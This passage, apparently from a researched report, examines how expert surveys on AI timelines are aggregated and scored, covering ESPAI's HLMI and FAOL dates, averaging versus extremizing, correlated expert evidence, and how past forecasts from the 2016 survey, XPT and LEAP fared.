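Merging the two milestones accounts for almost all of the 26-year delay at the 50% point. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps them apart, his settings and the original ones give very similar 50% years. The median matters more at the other two points. Using it moves the 20% year from about 2036 to 2048 and brings the 80% year forward, to before either of the original curves reaches 80%. Merging alone could not do that, because the average of two curves always lies between them. The mean for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because some respondents put the event very far off or doubt it will happen at all.

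The last digits of these dates are not very reliable. Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL, but Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110.

Not everyone who sees the HLMI and FAOL dates as contradictory would average them. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, agrees that it makes no sense for machines to beat people at every task in 2047 but take until 2116 to automate every occupation. It concludes that researchers were probably thinking much more clearly about tasks, and it treats 2047 as a late but reasonable date. A reader who accepts that should discard the FAOL answers, while one who thinks people notice the hard parts of automation only when they picture whole jobs should discard the HLMI answers. Averaging makes sense only for readers who can't tell which wording misleads people more.

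Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so weighting every respondent equally would move the date when the merged mean reaches 50% from the 2070s to the 2060s.

Adamczewski has a good reply to anyone who objects to merging in principle. Grace and colleagues had already combined the two answer formats, which produced HLMI estimates 17 years apart, so anyone who rejects all merging would also have to reject the 2047 figure. Adamczewski describes his confidence in this change as "moderate".

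AI Impacts endorsed the work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and published the code. Outsiders can now test other analysis choices far more easily, because the earlier analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The merged figure hasn't replaced the separate ones. Portfolio's account of the newest round still gives one date for tasks and another for occupations.

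### A belief that may belong to nobody

Whichever method the analyst uses, the aggregate curve need not resemble anything a respondent believes. Take three people and two years.

| | HLMI by 2040 | HLMI by 2060 | Chance of arrival in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Respondent B | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Median curve | 30% | 60% | 30% |
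| Mean curve | 33% | 53% | 20% |

The median curve takes B's probability for 2040 and A's for 2060, which gives a 30% chance that HLMI arrives between those years. The mean curve gives 20%, and no respondent's estimate matches either figure. A thinks HLMI will come either soon or not for a long time, B thinks the years between 2040 and 2060 are the most likely, and C doubts it will come by 2060. Neither curve preserves any of these opinions.

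An aggregate can still be useful, but "researchers believe there is a 50% chance by 2047" is wrong if it suggests that many researchers hold that belief. A clumsier but accurate wording is "the average of researchers' fitted curves reaches 50% in 2047."

### What to report

Adamczewski asks writers not to reduce the survey to the single year when the curve reaches 50%. He suggests giving two points on the curve to show the uncertainty, along with the range of answers from the middle half of the experts to show how much they disagree. In his version, the median expert thinks it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of the experts' answers range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

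Those ranges are the most useful part of the reanalysis, and the part he is surest of. A quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He considered showing a wider band, but the middle 95% of the individual curves covers almost the whole chart. The experts disagreed similarly about far more ordinary things. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 30% to 90% that machines would replace retail salespeople by 2043.

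Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The merged data include people asked about tasks and people asked about occupations, in two answer formats. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

For writers with very little space, he suggests a shorter sentence saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That wording is too strong, because few readers would guess from "most likely" that the curve gives this period a 60% chance, with 20% for an earlier date and 20% for a later one or none.

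His case for a single merged headline rests partly on which date other works cite when the organisers publish two. He checked the first 20 scholarly works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. If each of the six had picked one of the two dates at random, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The sample is small, but it suggests a real preference for the earlier and more dramatic date.

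Adamczewski didn't count news articles, which may mention the later date a little more often. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* has only HLMI in its headline but reports both milestones in the text. *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, from the Spanish-language news site Vive USA, also has only one milestone in its headline, but its text opens with 2047 and gives 2116 several paragraphs later.

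Writers who mention both dates sometimes attribute the 69-year gap to the time adoption takes, but the survey rules this out because both questions were about feasibility. Vive USA tells its readers that machines may surpass people at any task without all jobs disappearing at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

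## What averaging assumes about the experts' evidence

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give a result between the lowest and highest answers. The right answer sometimes lies outside that range, depending on how much evidence the experts share.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (*h*+1)/(*n*+2). Two experts have each seen one flip land heads, so each says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, they have one flip of evidence between them, and someone who hears both forecasts should also say 2/3. If they saw different flips, the evidence is two heads in two flips and the answer is 3/4, but any average of the two forecasts is still 2/3. With ten experts who each saw a different flip land heads, the right answer would be 11/12,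 or about 92%, and the average would still be 67%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that averaging counts the experts' shared starting probability twice. Before any flips, everyone put the chance of heads at 1/2, and each expert's 2/3 combines that probability with the flip she saw. Their correction for separate flips multiplies the average by 1.5 and subtracts half of the starting probability, which gives 1.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/2 = 3/4.

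The forecasts alone don't reveal whether the experts saw the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and two experts each see it land heads once. Each expert puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 4/5. The correction also depends on what the experts are forecasting.

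*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a more extreme case. Two experts each receive a random digit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the digits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, and no formula can turn two 50% forecasts into a better one, although anyone who saw both digits would know the answer.

Ideally, a forecaster would collect all the experts' evidence and make one forecast from it. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, repeat an older list of reasons why this is rarely possible: there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts can't always identify what their intuitions rest on. All three apply to AI. For example, a researcher who has tested an unreleased model can give a survey her probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, but she probably can't disclose what she saw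 in the tests.

### Why the average is too cautious

Even if every expert is perfectly calibrated, their average usually isn't. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved this for forecasts of quantities, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved it for yes-or-no events. Any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and errs toward underconfidence.

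The coin of unknown bias shows the effect when two experts watch separate flips.

| What the two experts saw | How often this happens | Average forecast | Next flip lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/3 of the time | 67% | 75% |
| One head, one tail | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 33% | 25% |

Each expert is calibrated, because the next flip lands heads 67% of the time when she says 67%. The average is not calibrated, because the next flip lands heads 75% of the time when the average is 67%. Averaging still captures two thirds of the possible improvement in expected Brier score (lower is better), which is 0.222 for one expert alone, 0.213 for the average, and 0.208 for someone who saw both flips.

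A short piece of algebra shows that this isn't peculiar to coins. Let *y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let *p*ᵢ be expert *i*'s forecast and *p̄* the experts' mean, and write E for the average over many events. If an expert is calibrated, a share *p* of the events to which she gives probability *p* will happen, so E[*y p*ᵢ] = E[*p*ᵢ²]. Averaging over the experts and subtracting E[*p̄*²] from both sides gives

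E[*p̄*(*y* − *p̄*)] = E[variance of the *p*ᵢ].

If the average were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is the experts' disagreement, which is positive unless they always agree. So if they sometimes disagree, events must happen more often than the average predicts when it is high, and less often when it is low. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* also describes underconfidence that grows with the crowd's diversity, and proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

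All of this assumes calibrated experts, but real experts often give ranges that are too narrow. Averaging helps offset this by widening the combined forecast. Hora found that an equal-weight average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the individual experts. In his data, most of the gain came from the first five or six people. If AI researchers are overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's participants were, their narrow ranges partly offset the extra width that averaging adds, and correcting only for that width would make the forecast worse.

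### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing the average away from the middle to make up for evidence the experts don't share. The usual formula works on log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). The analyst averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies by a factor *a*:

ln(*P*/(1−*P*)) = *a* × mean of ln(*p*ᵢ/(1−*p*ᵢ)).

With *a* = 1 this is the geometric mean of odds. If three experts say 60%, 70% and 80%, their mean log-odds is 0.88, which corresponds to 71%. With *a* = 2 that doubles to 1.76, or 85%, higher than any of the three forecasts.

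ESPAI's answers contain too many zeros for a mean of log-odds, but an analyst can apply the same extremizing to the published mean curve. With *a* = 2, the chance of HLMI by 2031 falls from 20% to 6%, and the chance by 2110 rises from 80% to 94%. The 50% year stays at 2047, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. Extremizing therefore leaves the headline date unchanged but makes a very early or very late arrival of HLMI much less likely.

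Satopää and colleagues built a model that connects the size of the push to the evidence. In the model, there is a pool of many small pieces of information, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their total is above zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool and works out the probability from that. The size of the push depends on how much of the pool each forecaster sees and how much of that the others see too. Suppose two forecasters each see a quarter of the pool and both say 60%.

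| Share of their information that overlaps | Right combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Half | 64% |
| All | 60% |

Averaging is right when the experts all have the same evidence. When none of their evidence overlaps, the best method resembles a vote in which better-informed experts count for more. In between, the average needs to be moved toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The right adjustment is larger when there are more forecasters or their sources are more varied, and smaller when they work together.

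Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts that 44 superforecasters made about 123 world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The plain mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of log-odds 0.128, and the model 0.123. Forecasting the overall frequency for every event would have scored 0.152. The model improved on both averages, but only modestly and on a single set of questions. Earlier work from the same forecasting project found that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Team members know a lot and share it with each other, so each forecast already contains most of what the group knows.

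### Away from what?

Pushing an average away from 50% makes sense only if 50% is where an uninformed person would start. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%, even though it is closer to 50%. They therefore define extremizing as moving the average further from the base rate that everyone accepts.

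The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose the 5% median for extinction from AI should be extremized by a factor of 2. Extremizing from 50% lowers it to 0.3%, while extremizing from a base rate of 1% raises it to 22%. Weather records supply the base rate in the Phoenix case, but nobody has such records for human extinction from AI, and the reference-class problem leaves several candidate base rates for HLMI.

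In some cases the average should move back toward the base rate, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. In a variant of the coin example, two experts have each seen two flips. One saw two heads and says 75%, and the other saw a head and a tail and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If all four flips were different, the evidence is three heads in four flips and the right answer is 67%. If the experts had one flip in common, it must have been a head, since one of them saw only heads. The evidence is then two heads in three flips, and the right answer is 60%, which is below the average because the average counts the shared head twice.

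Anti-extremizing is more likely to be right when the experts share much of their evidence and the person combining the forecasts hasn't seen it. In the coin example, the experts must also disagree. If both had said 75% and had one head in common, the right answer would have been 80%, which is above the average. In one of the models Lichtendahl and colleagues studied, where the evidence follows a bell curve, anti-extremizing is right for some pairs of forecasts even if the experts share no evidence.

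### How many observations are 2,778 answers?

AI researchers read the same papers, try the same new models and see the same benchmark scores. Their evidence overlaps far more than that of the two analysts in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, one living in Russia and one in the United States, who follow different local news. The researchers' HLMI dates shifted a lot after ChatGPT came out, as one would expect if much of their evidence is public.

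A simple formula shows what this does to the value of a large sample. Suppose each respondent's answer misses the truth by some error, the errors are equally large on average, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*. Then the mean of *n* answers is only as accurate as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*)

independent answers. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ* and never passes it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 2,778 respondents |
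|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the last 2,678 respondents together add the equivalent of less than one independent answer. Satopää and colleagues' model uses the same expression, with the overlap between forecasters in place of *ρ*, to help set how far to extremize.

Nobody knows what *ρ* is for AI researchers, and it can't be estimated from the survey data. If public benchmark scores make AI look more capable than it is, every answer shifts toward earlier dates by a similar amount, and the spread between answers stays the same. The spread reflects only the errors that respondents don't share, which are the ones that averaging removes. ESPAI's respondents disagree enormously, so there is a lot of this kind of error, but the shared error could still be large.

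The survey's 2,778 answers count as roughly 2,778 observations of what researchers think, apart from the doubts about who responded, but as far fewer observations when used as evidence about when HLMI will arrive. A few dozen people with unusual evidence could add more to that forecast than another thousand authors from the same conferences. Researchers at the frontier companies are the obvious candidates, since they see models before release.

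Researchers do have some separate evidence, because someone who works on robotics knows things about robots that a language-model specialist doesn't. Some extremizing may be right, but it is hard to say how much. Analysts normally choose the factor *a* by testing several values on questions whose answers are known and keeping the one that scores best. They can't do this for HLMI or human extinction, because no questions about either have been resolved. They could borrow a factor from geopolitical forecasting, but the right factor there differs between superforecaster teams and other groups.

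Satopää and colleagues' model can estimate the overlap in forecasters' information without resolved questions, using only the forecasts themselves. It treats similar forecasts as a sign of shared information and dissimilar ones as a sign of separate information. Applied to ESPAI's answers, it would probably infer very little overlap and move the combined forecast strongly toward 0% or 100%. But some of the disagreement arises because some respondents were asked for a year and others for a probability, which isn't information about AI.

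There is a good argument for leaving the average unadjusted in this situation. Neyman and Roughgarden asked how much of the benefit of having all the experts' evidence a method of combining forecasts can guarantee, however that evidence overlaps. They assumed only that each expert's evidence is less useful when more is already known, which excludes cases like the two random digits.

| Method | Guaranteed share, two experts | Guaranteed share, seven experts |
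|---|---|---|
| Pick one expert at random | 50% | 14% |
| Average the forecasts | 71% | 25% |
| Average, then extremize away from a known base rate | 76% | 31% |

They also proved that, without a known base rate, no method can guarantee more than 71% for two experts or about 27% for seven. The plain average is therefore close to the best possible guarantee in that case. Long-range AI questions have no agreed base rate, so a published average is a reasonable choice, as long as readers don't mistake it for what someone with all the researchers' evidence would believe.

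### Weighting experts by their record

An analyst can give more weight to the better experts instead of stretching the average. In Cooke's method, the analyst identifies them with test questions that have known answers. For each question, an expert typically gives three values, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is calibrated, about one true value in ten will fall outside her range, and the rest will fall evenly above and below her middle value. To set her weight, the analyst multiplies a score for how well her results fit that pattern by a score for how narrow her ranges are. Experts with poor enough calibration get no weight, and one whose ranges missed four true values in ten would get little or none.

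Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by performance beats weighting them equally. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote a 1993 judgement by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do as well as more complex methods or better. Equal weights often produce a good best guess, but the case for performance weights is stronger when analysts need a trustworthy range. It is also hard to compare the two fairly. Testing the weighted average on the same questions used to set the weights gives it an unfair advantage. Holding some questions back for the test leaves fewer for telling good experts from lucky ones, and most studies have few questions to begin with.

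For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. An organiser could ask about benchmark scores due next year and weight experts' forecasts by their accuracy on those questions, but someone who predicts next year's scores well may have no special insight into HLMI. ESPAI has no test questions.

Weighting experts by skill also ignores overlap in their evidence. Suppose two experts have seen the same ten flips of a coin and a third has seen one other flip. A test of accuracy would rank the third expert last. But once the analyst has heard from one of the first two, the other adds no information, while the third still adds a flip. If all the experts share an error, no set of weights that adds up to 100% will remove it.

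### No rule does everything

Mathematicians have looked for a pooling rule that gives sensible results whatever the evidence. They listed properties that any good rule should have, but some of those properties are incompatible.

A good rule should respect marginal probabilities, which means that the group's probability for an event shouldn't depend on how finely the organisers divide up the other possibilities. Suppose one expert gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving before 2040, 10% between 2040 and 2060, and 10% later or never. Another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Both give the middle period 10%, so their arithmetic mean is also 10%. If the organisers instead take the geometric mean for each period and rescale the results to add up to 100%, the middle period gets 15%. The same method would have given 10% if they had asked only whether HLMI will arrive in that period.

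A good rule should also commute with Bayesian updating, meaning that when new public evidence arrives, the final figure should be the same whether the experts update before pooling or the organisers update the pooled figure. The mean doesn't have this property. Suppose two experts put HLMI by 2040 at 10% and 90%, and then a result comes out that is four times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. The mean of the old forecasts is 50%, which updates to 80%. If the experts update first, they move to 31% and 97%, and the mean is 64%. The geometric mean of odds gives 80% in either order.

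When there are at least three possible outcomes, the only rule with both properties is to copy one expert and ignore everyone else. Part of the reason is a theorem that Neyman and Roughgarden cite. The linear pool is the only method that keeps any probability on which all the experts agree and bases the group's figure for each event solely on their figures for that event. But the linear pool doesn't commute with updating unless one expert has all the weight.

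ESPAI's organisers use the mean, so their curve gives the same result however they divide up the years. But using the mean also means that a reader who revises the published curve after a major AI release will generally get a different figure from the one the organisers would get by surveying the same researchers again, even if every researcher revised correctly.

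## How expert forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive don't have an outcome yet. But researchers have also forecast smaller milestones, such as when AI would fold laundry, write good Python code or win a mathematics medal, and enough of those dates have passed for a first count of how many forecasts were right.

### What thirty outcomes can show

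We can learn little about a forecast from a single outcome. If a researcher gives AI a 30% chance of being able to do a task within five years, and it can do the task by then, that doesn't prove her wrong. The outcome favours a colleague's forecast of 60% over hers, but only by two to one.

Thirty tasks make a better test of a forecaster. If she gives each task a 30% chance of success, she should expect about nine successes and, if the tasks are independent, a 95% chance that the count falls between 5 and 14. Twenty successes would show that her probabilities were too low.

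But AI tasks aren't independent, because one advance can make many of them achievable. Suppose she thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that each task has a 55% chance of success if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The average is still 30% per task, but she will see either about 16 successes or only one or two, and almost never nine. Even if she is perfectly calibrated over many such sets, she can look badly wrong on any one of them. The correlation between tasks in this example is 0.3, so by the formula for correlated survey answers, the thirty tasks provide about as much information as three independent ones.

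Early counts are also biased, because a question like "in what year will AI do this?" resolves soon only if AI does it soon. Scoring such questions as they resolve therefore counts the early arrivals first, which makes the forecasters look too pessimistic. Scoring every question as of a single date, including those whose event hasn't happened, avoids this bias.

### The 2016 milestones

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored ESPAI's first round in this way in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). In 2016 researchers had estimated the years by which each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The organisers called a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

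No official body decides whether a laboratory could do a task if it chose to, so Levermore made his own judgements in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He looked for public evidence that an AI system had done each task, and scored the forecasts at five and a half years to allow for the year in the definition. He judged that ten tasks had been achieved and 22 had not, and he was 90% confident that the true number achieved was between 7 and 15. The experts' median answers implied about nine.

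| Chance the experts gave | Tasks | Judged met |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore's post on the AI Impacts site gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Another copy of the post gives 0.19, but the dates and verdicts he lists for every task on the AI Impacts site reproduce the 0.21. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The score worsened to 0.27 when Levermore made every forecast 1.5 times slower, and to 0.29 when he made every forecast 1.5 times faster. He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate.

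The experts were accurate about the overall pace but much less so about individual tasks. A person who knew only that the experts expected about nine successes in 32, and gave every task 29%, would have scored 0.215. The experts' opinions about which tasks were easier barely improved on that score. Levermore rounded the forecasts, counting a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten as a flat 10%. This rounding doesn't explain the result, because drawing straight lines between the experts' points instead gives 0.22.

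Levermore reads the evidence on individual tasks more favourably. He randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31, which suggested to him that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. A single shuffle is a noisy comparison, and the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded forecasts is about 0.27. That is still worse than the experts' 0.21, so their ranking of the tasks probably contained some information, but their high and low forecasts were too far apart for it to improve the score.

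AI progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. It managed six tasks with forecasts below 50%, including writing good Python code, answering open-ended questions and explaining its own moves in a game. It failed at four tasks with forecasts of 50% or more, including folding laundry and winning at the computer game StarCraft. Several of the surprises came from one technology, the large language model, so the thirty tasks provide only about as much evidence as a few independent ones would.

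Whether the forecasts for the missed games were wrong also depends on what "feasible" means. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of winning at Angry Birds, a mobile-phone game, within six years, but Levermore found no public system that had. A well-funded laboratory might have been able to do it in a year but chosen not to try. Levermore says his count of ten is probably conservative for this reason, and because laboratories don't disclose everything they achieve.

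Changing the judgment on a single task can noticeably change the score. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts* on the forum LessWrong, a reader tried the high-school essay task on GPT-3.5 and gave its essay a 5 or perhaps a 6, short of the required high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 met the criterion and that OpenAI had probably finished developing those abilities by February 2023, but his rule counted only public results. Marking that task as met would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. That is as bad as the score he got when he tested making every forecast 1.2 times faster, so the score can't show whether the experts' forecasts were slightly too fast or too slow.

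Better data should now be available. The experts' 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks fall in 2026 or earlier. The other half of the 2016 sample gave probabilities for ten years ahead, which Levermore couldn't score in 2023 but which can be scored now that the ten years have passed. Comparing both halves' answers with what happened would test the two answer formats. For writing a song that reaches the top forty, the estimated chance by 2026 was 50% in one format and 27.5% in the other.

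### Forecasting what has already happened

Critics are harsher about the later rounds. In 2022, respondents estimated that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that AI could clearly do already.

Some of the medians did fall between the rounds, but mostly because six years had passed. The median for open-ended questions fell from ten years to about three, which moved the expected date from 2026 to about 2025. The median for a top-forty song fell from ten years to about five, which moved the expected date from 2026 to about 2027.

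If AI can already do a task, the right answer is zero years. A median above zero means that more than half of the respondents either hadn't heard of the achievement or thought it fell short of the description. Some probably hadn't heard of it, since a robotics specialist has no particular reason to follow speech transcription. Others may have thought it fell short, because phrases like "answer well" are open to interpretation.

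This is a worse sign than an ordinary forecasting error because it concerns the present. People who underrate what AI can do today will probably start their forecasts of HLMI from too low a point. ESPAI's organisers could easily address this by using tasks that AI has recently mastered as the kind of test questions that Cooke's method requires.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

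The XPT has several groups' forecasts of the same events, which Levermore had wished for. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; QuALITY, a test of reading long passages; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

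| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four outcomes, superforecasters by more. How strongly this counts against them depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. If a single advance drove all four, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results therefore favour the experts over the superforecasters by between about 4 to 1 and 65 to 1. The ratio is probably nearer the low end, since all four tests measure what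 language models can do. Also, the Olympiad question resolved by 2025 only because the medal came early.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions, with the two groups about equally accurate. The least and most accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

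The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' results on AI might therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as insight into language models.

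Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it only weakly beat the no-change rule and didn't beat the trend rule. Expert forecasts of AI benchmarks therefore need to add something to a simple extrapolation from last year's scores.

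More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so there is at least a named person to settle it. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, as both groups expect, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

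### LEAP's first results

LEAP is newer, and most of its forecasts have not yet resolved. Its median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one problem set. The question may be resolved using a different score, but the gap is large.

In April and May 2026 the panelists also forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview.

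The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this record was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions with more than seven months to go. A record can only rise, so the public's median was already too low, and the experts' median of 3.4 hours would be too once a model managed another 18 minutes. That wouldn't make the experts wrong, because a median of 3.4 hours means they thought a higher figure was as likely as not. The size of the final gap will be better evidence of their accuracy, but it will still be only one outcome.

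### The moving date

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the way people revise them is also evidence of their quality. A coherent forecaster shouldn't expect her own probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose she gives HLMI by 2040 a 30% chance and expects next year's results to move her to either 50% or 20%. She must think the rise has a one-in-three chance, because ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%. If she thought the two equally likely, she would expect to be at 35% on average next year, so she should say 35% now.

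This rule allows large revisions and revisions that are more likely to go in one direction than the other. In the example, the forecaster will probably lower her probability. The rule does not allow a drift that she could have predicted. If a forecaster's probability keeps rising year after year, she may be updating too slowly on new evidence.

The rule applies to probabilities, but surveys usually report a date. A 50% date should tend to move later as long as the event has not occurred. For example, someone who held the 2023 ESPAI curve would give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and she has learned nothing else, she rules out the earlier dates and rescales the remaining probabilities, which moves her 50% date to about 2052.

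The ESPAI dates have gone the other way.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date, HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the latest round and has the words "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle. Portfolio gives the HLMI date from the 2022 round as 2059 instead of 2060, and it stresses that the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier.

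The revisions to the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are weak evidence of a drift that the researchers should have predicted. The first, from 2061 to 2060, is too small to count, and the other two would move in the same direction half the time even if neither direction were predictable. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't show a steady drift either, because it moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. The largest HLMI shift came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and a coherent forecaster revises sharply when something surprising happens.

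The shift was also smaller than it looks. In the 2022 survey, the estimated chance of HLMI by 2060 was 50%. Interpolating between the published points of the 2023 curve gives roughly 60%. Ten percentage points is a modest revision after such an eventful year, but the curve is so flat around 2050 that it moves the 50% date 13 years earlier.

The respondents were not the same in each round, which makes the rounds harder to compare. Question wording is unlikely to explain the change in answers, since AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those in 2016 and 2022. Answers also changed in both question formats between 2016 and 2023. When respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer fell from 40 years to 20. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median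 rose from 30% to 50%. For full automation of labor (FAOL), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reported a median wait of 100 years, compared with 70 in the 2023 survey.

But Grace and colleagues widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so some of the 13-year shift could come from new respondents who had always expected HLMI sooner. The known differences between groups look too small to explain the shift. For example, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner, but a rise of 20 percentage points in their share would have moved the forecast by only about two years. An unmeasured difference could still have a larger effect. Without repeated answers from the same people, nobody can tell whether individual researchers revised their forecasts coherently.

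LEAP allows that comparison because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels. These probabilities give an expected level, and the no-drift rule applies directly to it.

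Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. So after the same nine months of AI news, roughly similar numbers of people made large revisions upward and downward. This is only one interval, and it would take several more rises in a row to suggest that the panel reacts too slowly.

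Opinion can also reverse. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site where people can revise their answers at any time, the dates for AGI moved later during 2025–26. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, whose latest answers date from December 2024, but it is a reason not to assume that the next ESPAI round will continue the move from 2060 to 2047 to 2042. Readers who are sure that the next date will be earlier should already have moved their own estimate to match.

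### From five years to fifty

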